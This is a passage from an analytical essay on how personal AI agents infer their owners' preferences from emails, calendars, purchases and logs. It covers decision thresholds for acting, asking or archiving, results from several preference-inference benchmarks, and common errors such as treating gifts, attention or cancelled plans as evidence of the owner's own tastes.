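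The first bracket is what the user gains if the system acts when she wants it to. Call this g. The second is the harm if it acts when she doesn't want it to. Call this h. Then pg = (1 − p)h, so the threshold is

p* = h ÷ (g + h).

The agent should act if p is above p*. Gumbo's rule for interruptions is the same formula, with g = B + M and h = F. For the old email, g is 1 and h is 200. The agent would need to be more than 99.5% sure before deleting it, so 95% is not enough. The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, which raises h and therefore p*.

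Asking is a third option, usually better than acting wrongly and worse than acting rightly, because the user has to answer a question either way. The system then normally has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, acts above the higher one, and asks in between.

An agent often has a milder fourth option, such as archiving the old email. Suppose archiving gains 0.8 if the owner doesn't want the email and loses 2 if she does, because she has to hunt for it. Asking her loses 0.5, then gains 1 if she doesn't want the email, because the agent can safely delete it.

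| Option | If unwanted (95%) | If wanted (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −200 | −9.05 |
| Archive | 0.8 | −2 | 0.66 |
| Ask | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should archive the email without asking. This agrees with another of Horvitz's principles, that a system should favor "doing less" but doing it correctly when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week and let the user find the day.

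Now suppose the email might be an unpaid bill, which the owner would forget if it left her inbox. Archiving a wanted email then loses 10 instead of 2. The value of archiving drops to 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26, so asking becomes the best option, with a value of 0.45.

The answer also depends on how sure the agent is that the owner doesn't want the email. With the numbers in the table, it should leave the email alone below 50%, ask between 50% and 83%, archive between 83% and about 99.9%, and delete only above that. A safe option such as archiving removes much of the need to ask, since without it the agent should ask anywhere from 50% to 99.75%.

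*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models. The value of a question is what the agent's best action would be worth after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus what its best action is worth now. For the old email this is 0.95 − 0.66 = 0.29, less than the 0.5 penalty for asking. For the possible bill it is 0.69. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 tests. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence was below a fixed level. That rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do, so it treats a newsletter and a will the same way.

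### The cost of interrupting

Critics of asking say that people use an agent to avoid this kind of work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people take time to recover from a badly timed interruption, and that the timing affects how well they do the task. Horvitz replies that the agent should include these burdens in its calculation and reduce them where possible. LookOut, for example, could learn how long its user spent on messages of different lengths and wait that long before offering help.

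The agent can also ask about many items together. If one answer settles what to do with fifty receipts, the burden of asking falls from 0.5 to 0.01 per receipt, and asking becomes much better than archiving. This works only if the owner would treat all fifty alike, and they may not, for example if one receipt is the proof of purchase for a broken laptop.

How burdensome a question is also depends on the setting. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant that is given a numerical penalty for asking a question and another for each word it writes. It can then guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. A list of interpretations may be fine on a large screen but tedious when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

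An agent that chooses its questions well can ask fewer of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system that simulates the answers a user might give and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, where users could easily correct the system after it answered, it often answered without asking first. Similarly, an agent has less need to ask before archiving a newsletter, which its owner can move back, than before deleting one, because she can't correct a deletion she never notices.

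Models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), models questioned simulated users, one of whom wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. One model asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while another asked about regions, local dishes and festivals before reaching diet in its fifth. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending partly on the task and on how many preferences the user had. These models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better, but a real owner might stop answering after the third question.

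### Approval without reading

If the owner says yes to everything, asking only delays a mistaken deletion. For the old email, asking would then be worth −9.05 − 0.5 = −9.55. Even if she wrongly approves the deletion of only one wanted email in twenty, asking is worth 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 200 = −0.05, and the agent would do better to leave the email alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* includes a formula for people who make mistakes. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U to her. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then the gain from waiting for her answer, compared with the better of acting and doing nothing, is

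Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how sharply her approval rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore most useful when the robot is very unsure and she can tell good proposals from bad ones. If her answers have nothing to do with U, the first term is zero and waiting can't help. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people's judgement is imperfect, a robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain.

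An adult clearing out her inbox is a much better judge than a toddler, but she may not be after answering two hundred questions. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for every action could place an "untenable burden" on users, even though some of their participants wanted to be asked each time. Approval steps have also failed to prevent losses.

Defenders of asking can reply that these are reasons to ask less often and to give the owner something to check. The question "Delete 2,000 emails?" makes it easy to approve without checking, but a list of the twelve that came from people she has written to gives her a realistic chance of spotting a mistake. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the messages behind an inference to decide whether to correct it, which suggests that people can use such evidence when they have it. The agent can also archive the emails she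 agrees to delete, so that she can get them back if she approved carelessly.

### Answers that mislead

Slovic's research counts against asking as well as for it, because it supports the worry that how a question is asked can sway the answer. In one experiment he describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way.

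People can also be sincere and mistaken, like the man in Marshall and colleagues' study who thought he could do without his 11,230 emails. An agent could guard against this by showing the owner a sample before it asks what to do with the rest.

Another remedy is to ask for facts. Questions like "Who were the heavy metal tickets for?" and "Do you still have the original letters?" have the same answer however the agent words them. The agent no longer has to guess the most important fact, though it still has to infer a preference from the answer.

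Facts won't settle what the woman should do with her father's emails, because she has yet to form a preference. Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If a doctor's questions help create a patient's preference, the doctor should recognise this and avoid dominating the patient. The two also need a longer conversation than consent normally involves. Slovic suggests that the patient weigh the reasons for each option until she has a rationale she can accept. An agent could do something similar by showing the woman some of the emails, setting out her options (including deciding later), and asking what matters to her about each. That might take an hour, which is reasonable for her father's emails but far too long for a parcel notice.

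## How accurately models recover preferences from records

In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a test called JARVIS-Bench to measure how well current models can tell what a person wants. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people used an app to log when they woke up and what they ate, worked on, watched and bought, sometimes adding a photo or a note about their mood. Each person also answered 100 four-option questions about their own preferences. The researchers then had 54 language models predict the answers.

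### What models learned from daily logs

The models took the test under five "memory conditions". Each gave them everything in the condition before it and something more.

| What the model had | Mean of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| The first 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| The full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| The log and a written profile (a "persona") | 50.7% | 58.9% |
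| The log, the profile and a summary of the person's survey answers | 61.7% | 73.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. With no information about the person, the models scored about 35%, presumably because some preferences are more common than others and the wording of a question can hint at the answer. The full log added another 12 points on average, and 20 for GPT-6 Astra, the best model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour contributes much more than a description of the person, since the profile added only 3.5 points. But the models always had the log before they got the profile, and the log may already have revealed much of what the profile contained, so the test can't show which contributes more.

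A bigger problem is that about half the events in the logs never happened. People forget to log things, so Zhang and colleagues had language models fill the gaps with synthetic events. Working from a summary of each person's survey answers, the models planned which events would hint at which preferences and added them to the log, for example as a late dinner or a change in the order of someone's errands. The models being tested were therefore partly looking for clues based on the same answers they had to predict. Each participant checked a sample of the synthetic events and confirmed that the log still seemed like a plausible record of their life, but their real records might not have contained the same clues.

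To find out how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues gave four models only the real events.

| Model | No history | Real events only | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that the synthetic events strengthen an existing signal, but that signal looks weak. For the first three models, the real events alone produced between a fifth and a little under half of the improvement, and the fourth did better with no history than with the real events alone. Some of the drop may come from the logs being about half as long. GPT-6 Astra wasn't part of this check, but its 55.0% probably overstates what it could have learned from real events alone.

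The 73.2% accuracy is even further from what an agent could achieve with records alone, because it depends on a summary of the person's own survey answers. An agent would have those answers only if its owner had already filled in a long questionnaire. The summary was deliberately vague and named no question or option, so the model still had to infer the answers, and it got more than a quarter of them wrong.

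Nobody knows how many of those answers another person could have got right. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any people, reasoning that a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. A husband or an old friend would still have been a useful comparison, as would the participants' own answers a month later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

It is also hard to say how the results carry over to an inbox. Someone who logs her lunch and how she felt about it is deliberately describing her own life, while most of an inbox is other people's writing. But an inbox can cover twenty years instead of six weeks.

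When Zhang and colleagues removed all entertainment events from the log, three GPT-5 models' scores on questions about leisure fell by an average of 12.8 points. Removing waking, bedtime and naps lowered their scores on questions about daily routine by only 0.7 points, because the rest of the log already showed when people were awake.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when someone would want help. Participants had marked 111 of 254 logged moments as ones where they would have liked an agent to step in. The usual score for such a test is F1, which combines precision, P (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right), with recall, R (the share of the true cases it finds):

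F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The best of ten models scored 0.705, compared with 0.61 for answering "yes" every time. No model identified the participant's own reason for wanting help in more than 44 of the 111 cases. An agent that gets the reason wrong is likely to offer the wrong help, even if it offers it at the right moment. These models were smaller or older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current ones may do better.

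### Looking up facts and spotting habits

Models do much better when the answer is a fact or a simple habit. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a computer set up as if it belonged to Michael Scott, a character in the television comedy *The Office*. Its records include 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders. The accounts are linked, so a trip to Philadelphia shows up in his email, calendar and bank statement. Of the 184 tasks, 11 require the agent to work out a habit that no single record states, such as how much he usually tips on food deliveries.

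Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved nine of these eleven tasks (82%). In the first version of *MyPCBench*, from May 2026, GPT-5.4 solved none. Newer models have superseded both.

Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 may come from its tools rather than a much better understanding of Michael. The Claude agents could type commands to search and add up his records, while GPT-5.4 had to click through his apps one screen at a time. In the June version, every agent could type commands, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the eleven. (It is unclear how much the newer model contributed, because the May version's overall scores for GPT-5.4 are identical to the June version's scores for GPT-5.5 without commands.) On JARVIS-Bench, where models only read the log, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 48.7%.

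To work out someone's usual tip, an agent mostly has to find the orders and do the arithmetic. Under the marking scheme, only the pattern in the records counts as correct, so an agent gets full marks for reporting that Michael tips 15%, even if he is embarrassed by it and would like to tip more.

Finding the right records can be harder than interpreting them. For *PersonaBench*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote chats, conversations with an AI assistant and purchase histories for 15 invented people, then asked models 582 questions about them, such as which films someone likes. In the main test, half the material was irrelevant chatter and routine shopping. The best search method found only about a third of the passages the models needed. With that method, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model and the best of those tested, had an F1 of 0.28. Its F1 rose to 0.52 when the researchers gave it the right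 passages, so both the search and the reading were weak.

Newer models are far better at reading records. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 invented people whose messages and calendars only hint at the facts. For example, a person's records might mention picking up prescriptions from a pharmacy without naming the illness. Each model received the whole log, so it didn't have to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.8% on facts it could find in one app, 86.0% on facts that required both apps, and 74.5% on broader patterns, such as a person's motives, values or rules for making decisions.

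This comparison is more informative than most because the same model read the same records, so a better search tool or a more talkative subject can't explain the difference of about 20 points between single facts and patterns. The scoring may explain part of it, since a pattern question often requires three or more facts and the model loses marks for leaving one out.

Brown and colleagues also ran every question three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks all three times on 84.9% of the single-app facts, but only 32.4% of the patterns. Incomplete answers that earned partial credit explain some of that drop, and inconsistency probably explains some of the rest. An agent that describes its owner slightly differently each time could keep a folder one day and archive it a few days later.

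Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse still on questions that required it to apply what it had inferred, scoring 64.2%. In one, a person says she feels fine and asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a few days. A good answer depends on noticing from her records what the pill is for.

### What purchases predict

Researchers were trying to infer personality from bank records before language models could do it. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) obtained a year of transactions from 2,193 users of a British money-management app, who also filled in a short personality questionnaire. They sorted the spending into 279 categories and trained a program to predict each person's questionnaire scores from the share of their spending in each category.

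The measure of accuracy was the correlation, r, between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the match is perfect. It averaged 0.15 for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extroversion, and was 0.33 for materialism, which is more closely tied to shopping. Squaring r shows that the predictions account for about 2% of the differences between people in the Big Five and 11% in materialism. Correcting for the shortness of the questionnaire raises the correlations to 0.21 for the Big Five and 0.42 for materialism.

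The individual links make sense. Extroverts spent more of their money on eating and drinking out, and materialistic people spent more on jewellery and less on donations. But spending revealed less than Facebook activity had in earlier studies. Gladstone and colleagues suggest this is partly because much of people's spending is for a partner or child, or on bills they have to pay. They also suggest that people use Facebook to show others who they are, whereas a bank statement is a by-product of what they do. Most of the records a personal agent reads are also by-products.

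Predictions from age and gender alone had an average correlation of 0.11 across all seven traits. Predictions from spending reached 0.19, and combining the two gave 0.20. Asking people their age and gender would therefore have achieved more than half the correlation obtained from their bank records.

Recent studies of shoppers mostly predict what shoppers will do next rather than what they are like. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) includes a test in which programs predicted which of 11 product categories a shopper would look at in later sessions. Predicting all 11 for every shopper missed none, but only 26.6% of the predictions were right, which gives an F1 of about 0.42. Repeating the categories from the shopper's history scored 0.504, and Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning step by step about the same history, scored 0.567.

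The model's reasoning helped, but less than copying the shopper's past behavior did. Copying may be enough for an agent that reorders coffee. It won't help with a purchase unlike any the person has made before, which is when understanding what she values would be most useful.

Models also tend to predict what people in general would do. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers' choices often reflect the model's prior knowledge instead of the history of the customer it is imitating, and describes this as a common fault. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) found that a model's choices matched some customers' much better than others'. Showing the model more examples of choices improved the match even when the examples were the same for every customer, because the model learned how shoppers generally behave. Showing it the customer's own earlier choices helped more, because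 it learned about that particular customer.

### Digital twins

What people say about themselves seems to be a better guide than their bank records. A digital twin is a language model that is given what a person has said about herself and then answers new questions as she would. Brown and colleagues describe work by Joon Sung Park's team, who interviewed 1,052 Americans and built a twin of each from the transcript. The twins' scores on a Big Five questionnaire correlated at 0.80 with the people's own. The comparison with bank records is unfair because an interview and a questionnaire are both self-reports, and someone who calls herself shy in one will probably do so in the other. Still, the result suggests that an agent could learn a lot from a conversation.

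The same twins had a normalized accuracy of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Normalized accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that is right 68% of the time scores 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. JARVIS-Bench scores are not corrected this way, so its 73.2% and Park's 0.85 are on different scales.

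*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study used Twin-2K-500, a dataset Olivier Toubia and colleagues built by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people from this group and on their digital twins, then compared the answers. The correlation between the people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

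Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Peng and colleagues define accuracy as

1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ the range of possible answers).

Researchers also calculate correlation across people, to test whether LLM-based digital twins can predict who will give higher answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) adds the correlation within one person's answers, which is high if the twin can predict which questions that person will answer with higher numbers.

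A twin can do well on two of these without capturing anything specific to any one person. Suppose three people rate, from 1 to 5, how much they want to keep each of three kinds of email, and the twin gives the average answer for everyone.

| | Family photos | Receipts | Shop offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The twin's answer for everyone | 5 | 3 | 2 |

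The twin's answers are off by an average of 4/9 of a point on a scale with a range of 4, so it is 89% accurate. It also puts the three kinds of email in the right order for Ana and Ben. But it gives the same answers for all three people, so those answers don't show who wants shop offers most. If the agent could keep only two kinds of email, it would delete Cara's offers and keep her receipts, when she would have preferred the opposite.

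Predicting what most people want is often good enough. Nearly everyone wants to keep family photos, so an agent that keeps them by default will avoid some terrible mistakes without any information about its owner. Personal records matter when owners' preferences differ, and a model can have a high accuracy score overall but do badly on those cases.

### Why the scores are so far apart

By choosing among these tests, someone could argue that models understand people very well or hardly at all.

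| Study | What the model had to do | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Write statements about the user | The user agreed | 76% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer 100 fixed questions from a log | The person's survey answer | 55.0% |
| Brown and colleagues | Find a fact in one app | A fact the researchers had hidden there | 94.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Work out a habit | The pattern in invented records | 82% |
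| *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* | Predict product categories | What the shopper looked at later | F1 of 0.567 |

The freedom to choose what to say makes a large difference. Imagine a model that knows 60 out of 100 things about a person and knows which ones they are. If it can pick ten statements to make, all ten will be right. If it has to answer a four-option question about each of the 100 things, it will get the 60 right and guess 10 of the remaining 40, for a score of 70%. So the 76% for general user models and the 55% on JARVIS-Bench don't show that one system knew its users better than the other. For an agent cleaning an inbox, the fixed questions are the closer match, because it can't skip the emails it doesn't understand. (It can leave them where they are, which is a decent substitute.)

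A user will probably accept a statement as general as "values time with family" whether or not the model has learned anything about her. With a four-option question, the model must rule out three alternatives, some of which may be just as flattering.

How accurately a model predicts choices depends heavily on the options it is given. Wang and colleagues' 86.6% for Amazon purchases, for example, came from picking five items from lists with 40 decoys. If a list also held ten real purchases, five random picks would include at least one of them 69% of the time. With only one real purchase, they would include it 12% of the time. So 86.6% would be a much larger improvement over chance if each list held one real purchase than if it held ten.

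It also matters which choices the researchers count. *OPeRA* (2025) tests how well models predict a shopper's next action in an online shop, using 527 recorded sessions. Only 6.4% of the clicks in the data were purchases, while 20.8% were on reviews. A model could predict these actions well by learning how people move around a shopping site, while inferring little about what any of them wants to own.

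The tests also differ in what they count as correct. JARVIS-Bench uses stated preferences, and the shopping tests use revealed ones. A model that predicted the wine buyer's next order would succeed on a shopping test, but it would lose a mark on a survey if it said he wants the merchant's email every day. Neither test would show whether the model could infer that he would, on reflection, want to unsubscribe.

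## Where categories mislead about a person

An accuracy score measures how often a model is wrong about people, but not why. In many cases the model correctly labels a record as a metal concert, a book purchase or a popular photo, but draws the wrong conclusion about the person from it. Venkatachary's January 2026 list of known problems with Google's Personal Intelligence includes several errors like this. They have different causes, so evidence that would correct one may not correct another.

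### Someone else's tastes

Suppose that 10% of people like heavy metal, and that 20% of them buy tickets to a metal concert in a given year, as do 2% of everyone else, as a present or to keep a friend company. Out of 1,000 people, 100 like metal and 20 of them buy tickets. Of the other 900, 18 buy tickets. If the agent finds a receipt for metal tickets, the chance that the buyer likes metal is therefore 20 in 38, or about 53%.

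That is much higher than 10%, so the receipt is real evidence, but the agent still has little more than a coin toss. Each further piece of evidence changes the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | likes metal) ÷ P(evidence | doesn't like metal).

The odds start at 1 to 9. The receipt multiplies them by 20% ÷ 2% = 10, which makes them 10 to 9.

| What the agent has found | Latest evidence multiplies the odds by | Chance that the buyer likes metal |
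|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10% |
| One receipt | 10 | 53% |
| Two receipts, treated as unrelated | 10 | 92% |
| Two receipts, a year apart, from someone who may buy the same present again | 1.25 | 58% |
| One receipt with a gift message | 1/12 | 8% |

The two rows for a second receipt rest on different assumptions about repeat purchases. Multiplying by 10 again is correct only if non-fans who have bought metal tickets before are no more likely than other non-fans to buy them again. But someone who bought tickets for a brother's birthday may do the same the next year. Suppose 50% of fans who bought tickets one year buy them again the next, and 40% of non-fans who bought them do too. The second receipt then raises the chance that the person is a fan only from 53% to 58%. An agent that counts receipts without considering this will become overconfident.

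The last row assumes that 5% of fans' purchases include a gift message, compared with 60% of other people's. The message is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the buyer isn't a fan than the receipt is that he is. It also suggests that he values the recipient, since a man who buys his brother concert tickets probably cares about his brother.

A receipt is weaker evidence about the buyer when people often buy the item for others. Kindelan (2018), in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram*, mentions the familiar case of someone who buys a present for a friend's new baby and then sees advertisements for baby products. If 5% of adults have a baby, and 90% of them buy a baby toy in a given year compared with 30% of other adults, then only 14% of the people who buy baby toys have a baby. Parents of babies are three times as likely to buy one, but other adults far outnumber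 them.

Venkatachary notes that when a household shares a YouTube account, the system may attribute one person's interests to another. If a teenager and her grandfather share an account, for example, its history might suggest one person who loves both make-up tutorials and steam engines. More viewing would strengthen this impression. To tell their interests apart, the agent would need to know who was watching, which it might infer from the device or the time of day.

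Google's model also misidentifies relationships, for example by labelling a mother as a grandmother or a sibling as a friend. These errors can stop the agent from correcting other mistakes. If it labels the brother as a friend, it may not connect the concert tickets with a calendar entry that reads "Bro's 40th".

### The right person, for another reason

A record can mislead even when it is about the right person. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The model might conclude that he loves golf, but he goes there because he loves his son.

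Every photo fits both explanations, that the father likes golf and that he goes to be with his son, so more photos like these wouldn't help the agent choose between them. It would learn more from one Saturday when the son was ill. The father probably likes golf if he played anyway, and probably doesn't if he stayed at home. Photos of the son playing while the father carries the bag would also help.

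Google suggests that the user tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That removes the wrong preference but leaves out what he values. An agent with only this correction might decline the next invitation to the golf course, and he would miss a morning with his son, which was his reason for going.

### Attention that isn't liking

Advertising companies had been inferring interests from people's behaviour for years before language models could read an inbox, and three studies asked people to judge the results. Although those systems were built for a different purpose, a personal agent can make the same mistake they did, treating anything a person pays attention to as something she likes.

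NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* describes a 2022 paper by Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das. They created 14 new Facebook accounts and controlled everything the accounts did, so they could tell which action led to which inferred interest. Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to infer an interest in its subject. About 33% of the inferred interests were inaccurate or irrelevant. Sabir gives the example of someone who posts about how much he dislikes green cheese. Facebook would probably register the subject but miss the dislike.

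The researchers then asked 146 real users about their own labels, and 29.3% of the labels were for things that didn't interest them. This is close to the result for the artificial accounts, so those accounts' odd, scripted behaviour probably wasn't the only cause of the errors in the experiment.

Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, got a much worse result. They recruited 220 people in the United States and Pakistan and used a browser extension to collect the interests that Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate, had recorded for each. Facebook listed 524 interests per person on average, and eXelate listed nine. Each participant rated 20 randomly chosen interests on a five-point scale. The ratings excluded BlueKai's interests, which the company displayed as images. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests they rated.

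In the third study, Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, 963 American Facebook users looked up their labels and judged the list as a whole. Fifty-nine per cent called it accurate and 27% called it inaccurate.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabir, Lafontaine and Das | Individual Facebook interests | 29.3% not of interest |
| Bashir and colleagues | Individual interests from three companies | 27% of strong interest |
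| Pew Research Center | The whole Facebook list | 13% of users said "very" accurate, 46% "somewhat" |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because many labels describe something a person finds mildly interesting. When Bashir and colleagues counted only ratings of 4 or 5 as relevant, between 86% and 91% of participants had a profile that was less than half relevant. When they also counted ratings of 3, the share dropped to between 52% and 56%. Similarly, most of the people who told Pew their list was accurate said it was "somewhat" accurate.

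A mild interest may be good enough for an advertiser, who loses a fraction of a penny if the person ignores the advertisement, but it is a poor basis for deciding which newsletters to keep. Bashir and colleagues found little support in their data for the argument that advertisers may know people better than they know themselves, since someone may not realise she wants a car until she sees one advertised. For the most part, participants found the advertisements useful only when they already cared about the subject.

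The companies' profiles of the same person also differed. For most pairs of platforms, one company's profile of a typical user covered no more than a quarter of the interests in the other's. Facebook's profiles were the exception, because they were so long that they covered most of the interests in the others. Participants' recent browsing could explain less than 9% of the typical profile at Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate, while recent browsing and searches together could explain 45% of the typical Google profile. The remaining labels may have come from older activity, other devices or purchased data, so people often couldn't have worked out from their recent activity why they had a label.

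Pew's results suggest that Facebook's political labels fit moderates less well than liberals or conservatives. About half of the users had such a label, and 36% of the moderates among them said it didn't describe them well, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. If a moderate reads both sides, her latest argument with one side may be misread as support for it.

Few people could have corrected any of this, because 74% of the users in Pew's survey hadn't known that the list existed. That is a reason for a personal agent to show its owner the profile it has built, not just make it available in a settings menu.

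Attention can also come from grief. In December 2014 Facebook invited its users to share a "Year in Review", a collection of their photos from the past year. It automatically chose each month's most-liked photos and added a default message that began "It's been a great year!", according to Rappler, a news site. Eric Meyer, a web designer, saw a preview with a picture of his daughter Rebecca, who had died that June on her sixth birthday. MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014) quotes his blog post: "I didn't go looking for grief this afternoon, but it found me anyway".

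Facebook correctly judged that the photo was important but wrongly treated popular photos as happy ones. PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) points out that a photo connected with a sad memory can also collect many likes. A like on a picture of a sick child means something different from a like on a picture of a beach, but both count the same. Friends' comments would have made the difference clear.

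Meyer didn't think anyone had meant to hurt him. He blamed code that "works in the overwhelming majority of cases" (quoted in Wei, 2014, *Can we move past pure outrage?*). The label "popular photo" probably identifies a happy memory for most people in most years. But if a feature like this is right for 99% of 100 million users, it is wrong for the other million, who are the people it can hurt most. Average accuracy doesn't reflect how much each error hurts, because it counts a dull holiday photo and a dead child's face as one error each.

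### Plans that came to nothing

The model often assumes that a record of a transaction means a completed action, as with Venkatachary's returned book. It may conclude from a confirmation email that someone attended an event, and miss her later cancellation. A refund notice for the book would correct the model's mistake about the purchase, but not necessarily its inference about the buyer's taste. Someone who returns a novel the next day may have hated the first chapter or discovered that her husband had already bought it.

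Calendars contain even more plans that people didn't carry out. Tullio, Goecks and colleagues (2002), in *Augmenting Shared Personal Calendars*, followed seven people in a university department for two months and found that they attended only 52% of the 381 events on their calendars. An agent that assumed they had attended every event would have been wrong about almost half of them.

The calendars contained little to show which events people attended. People missed roughly 183 events, about 22 of them because they were at another event at the same time. Holidays and other all-day entries probably account for some of the rest, since they appeared on 60 of the 413 days of calendar data and often kept people from their usual meetings. The group was tiny and mostly students, so the 52% may not apply to other workplaces. In *The calendar as a sensor*, Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues reached a similar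 conclusion from a later field study of shared office calendars, where many reminders hid the events that really took place. To fix this, they combined the calendar with people's locations and social networks.

People often have good reasons to keep events on their calendars that they don't expect to attend. Tullio and colleagues describe a calendar as a "surrogate memory" that reminds its owner of an obligation even if she is going to miss the appointment, since she may still have to send her apologies or ask a colleague what happened. Routine meetings may also stay because removing them is a nuisance. An agent that deleted every event its owner was unlikely to attend would make her schedule more accurate but would also remove useful reminders.

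Many calendar entries are hard for an outsider to interpret. The same weekly lecture appeared on different people's calendars as "GVU Brown Bag", "brown bag" and "gvu bb". An entry may also describe someone else's plans. "Dentist 3pm" on a couple's shared calendar doesn't show which of them has the appointment, and "Tom in Leeds" may be there only to remind his wife to collect the children.

*Bayesphone*, by Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, describes a phone system that used calendar entries to predict whether its user would attend a meeting. The system used the meeting's time, place and organiser, the number of people invited, whether the meeting was a regular one, and how the user had replied. After training on 559 appointments, it predicted attendance correctly for 92 of 100 others. That result would be less impressive for a user who attends most meetings. If she goes to 90% of them, always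 predicting "yes" would be right about 90 times in 100.

Bayesphone used these predictions to decide whether a call should ring during a meeting. Users gave a dollar figure for how much an interruption would cost them. The system then calculated

expected cost of a call = P(attends) × cost in the meeting + (1 − P(attends)) × cost at that hour otherwise.

Suppose a ringing phone costs a user $10 in a meeting and $1 at her desk, and sending a certain caller to voicemail costs her $4. If the chance that she attends the meeting is 52%, as it was for Tullio and colleagues' group, letting the call ring has an expected cost of $5.68, so the phone should send it to voicemail. But the phone could ask her beforehand whether she is going. There is a 48% chance that she would say no, and letting the call ring at her desk would then save her $3. If she expects one such call, asking is worth $1.44, minus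 the cost of the interruption. If the chance that she attends is 95%, asking is worth only 15 cents before subtracting that cost. Asking is therefore worthwhile mainly for meetings whose calendar entries don't reveal whether she will go.

### Lives that changed

A label can be accurate for years and then suddenly become wrong. Venkatachary's anniversary dinner is an example, and the list includes divorce and a death in the family as changes that the model won't always know about. In Shaikh and colleagues' system, each proposition about the user loses relevance at a steady rate as it gets older. That works for a passing interest in wedding suits but poorly for a marriage, because "has a wife" should lose almost no relevance over twenty years and may then suddenly become false.

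An agent that assumes every couple is still together will usually be right. Suppose 2% of couples separate in a given year, and the agent last saw evidence that this couple was together a year ago. It can be 98% sure that they still are. But if an unwelcome suggestion of an anniversary dinner does 60 times as much harm as a welcome one does good, Horvitz's threshold for acting is 60 ÷ 61, or 98.4%. The agent should look for newer evidence, such as a recent booking for two, before suggesting the dinner.

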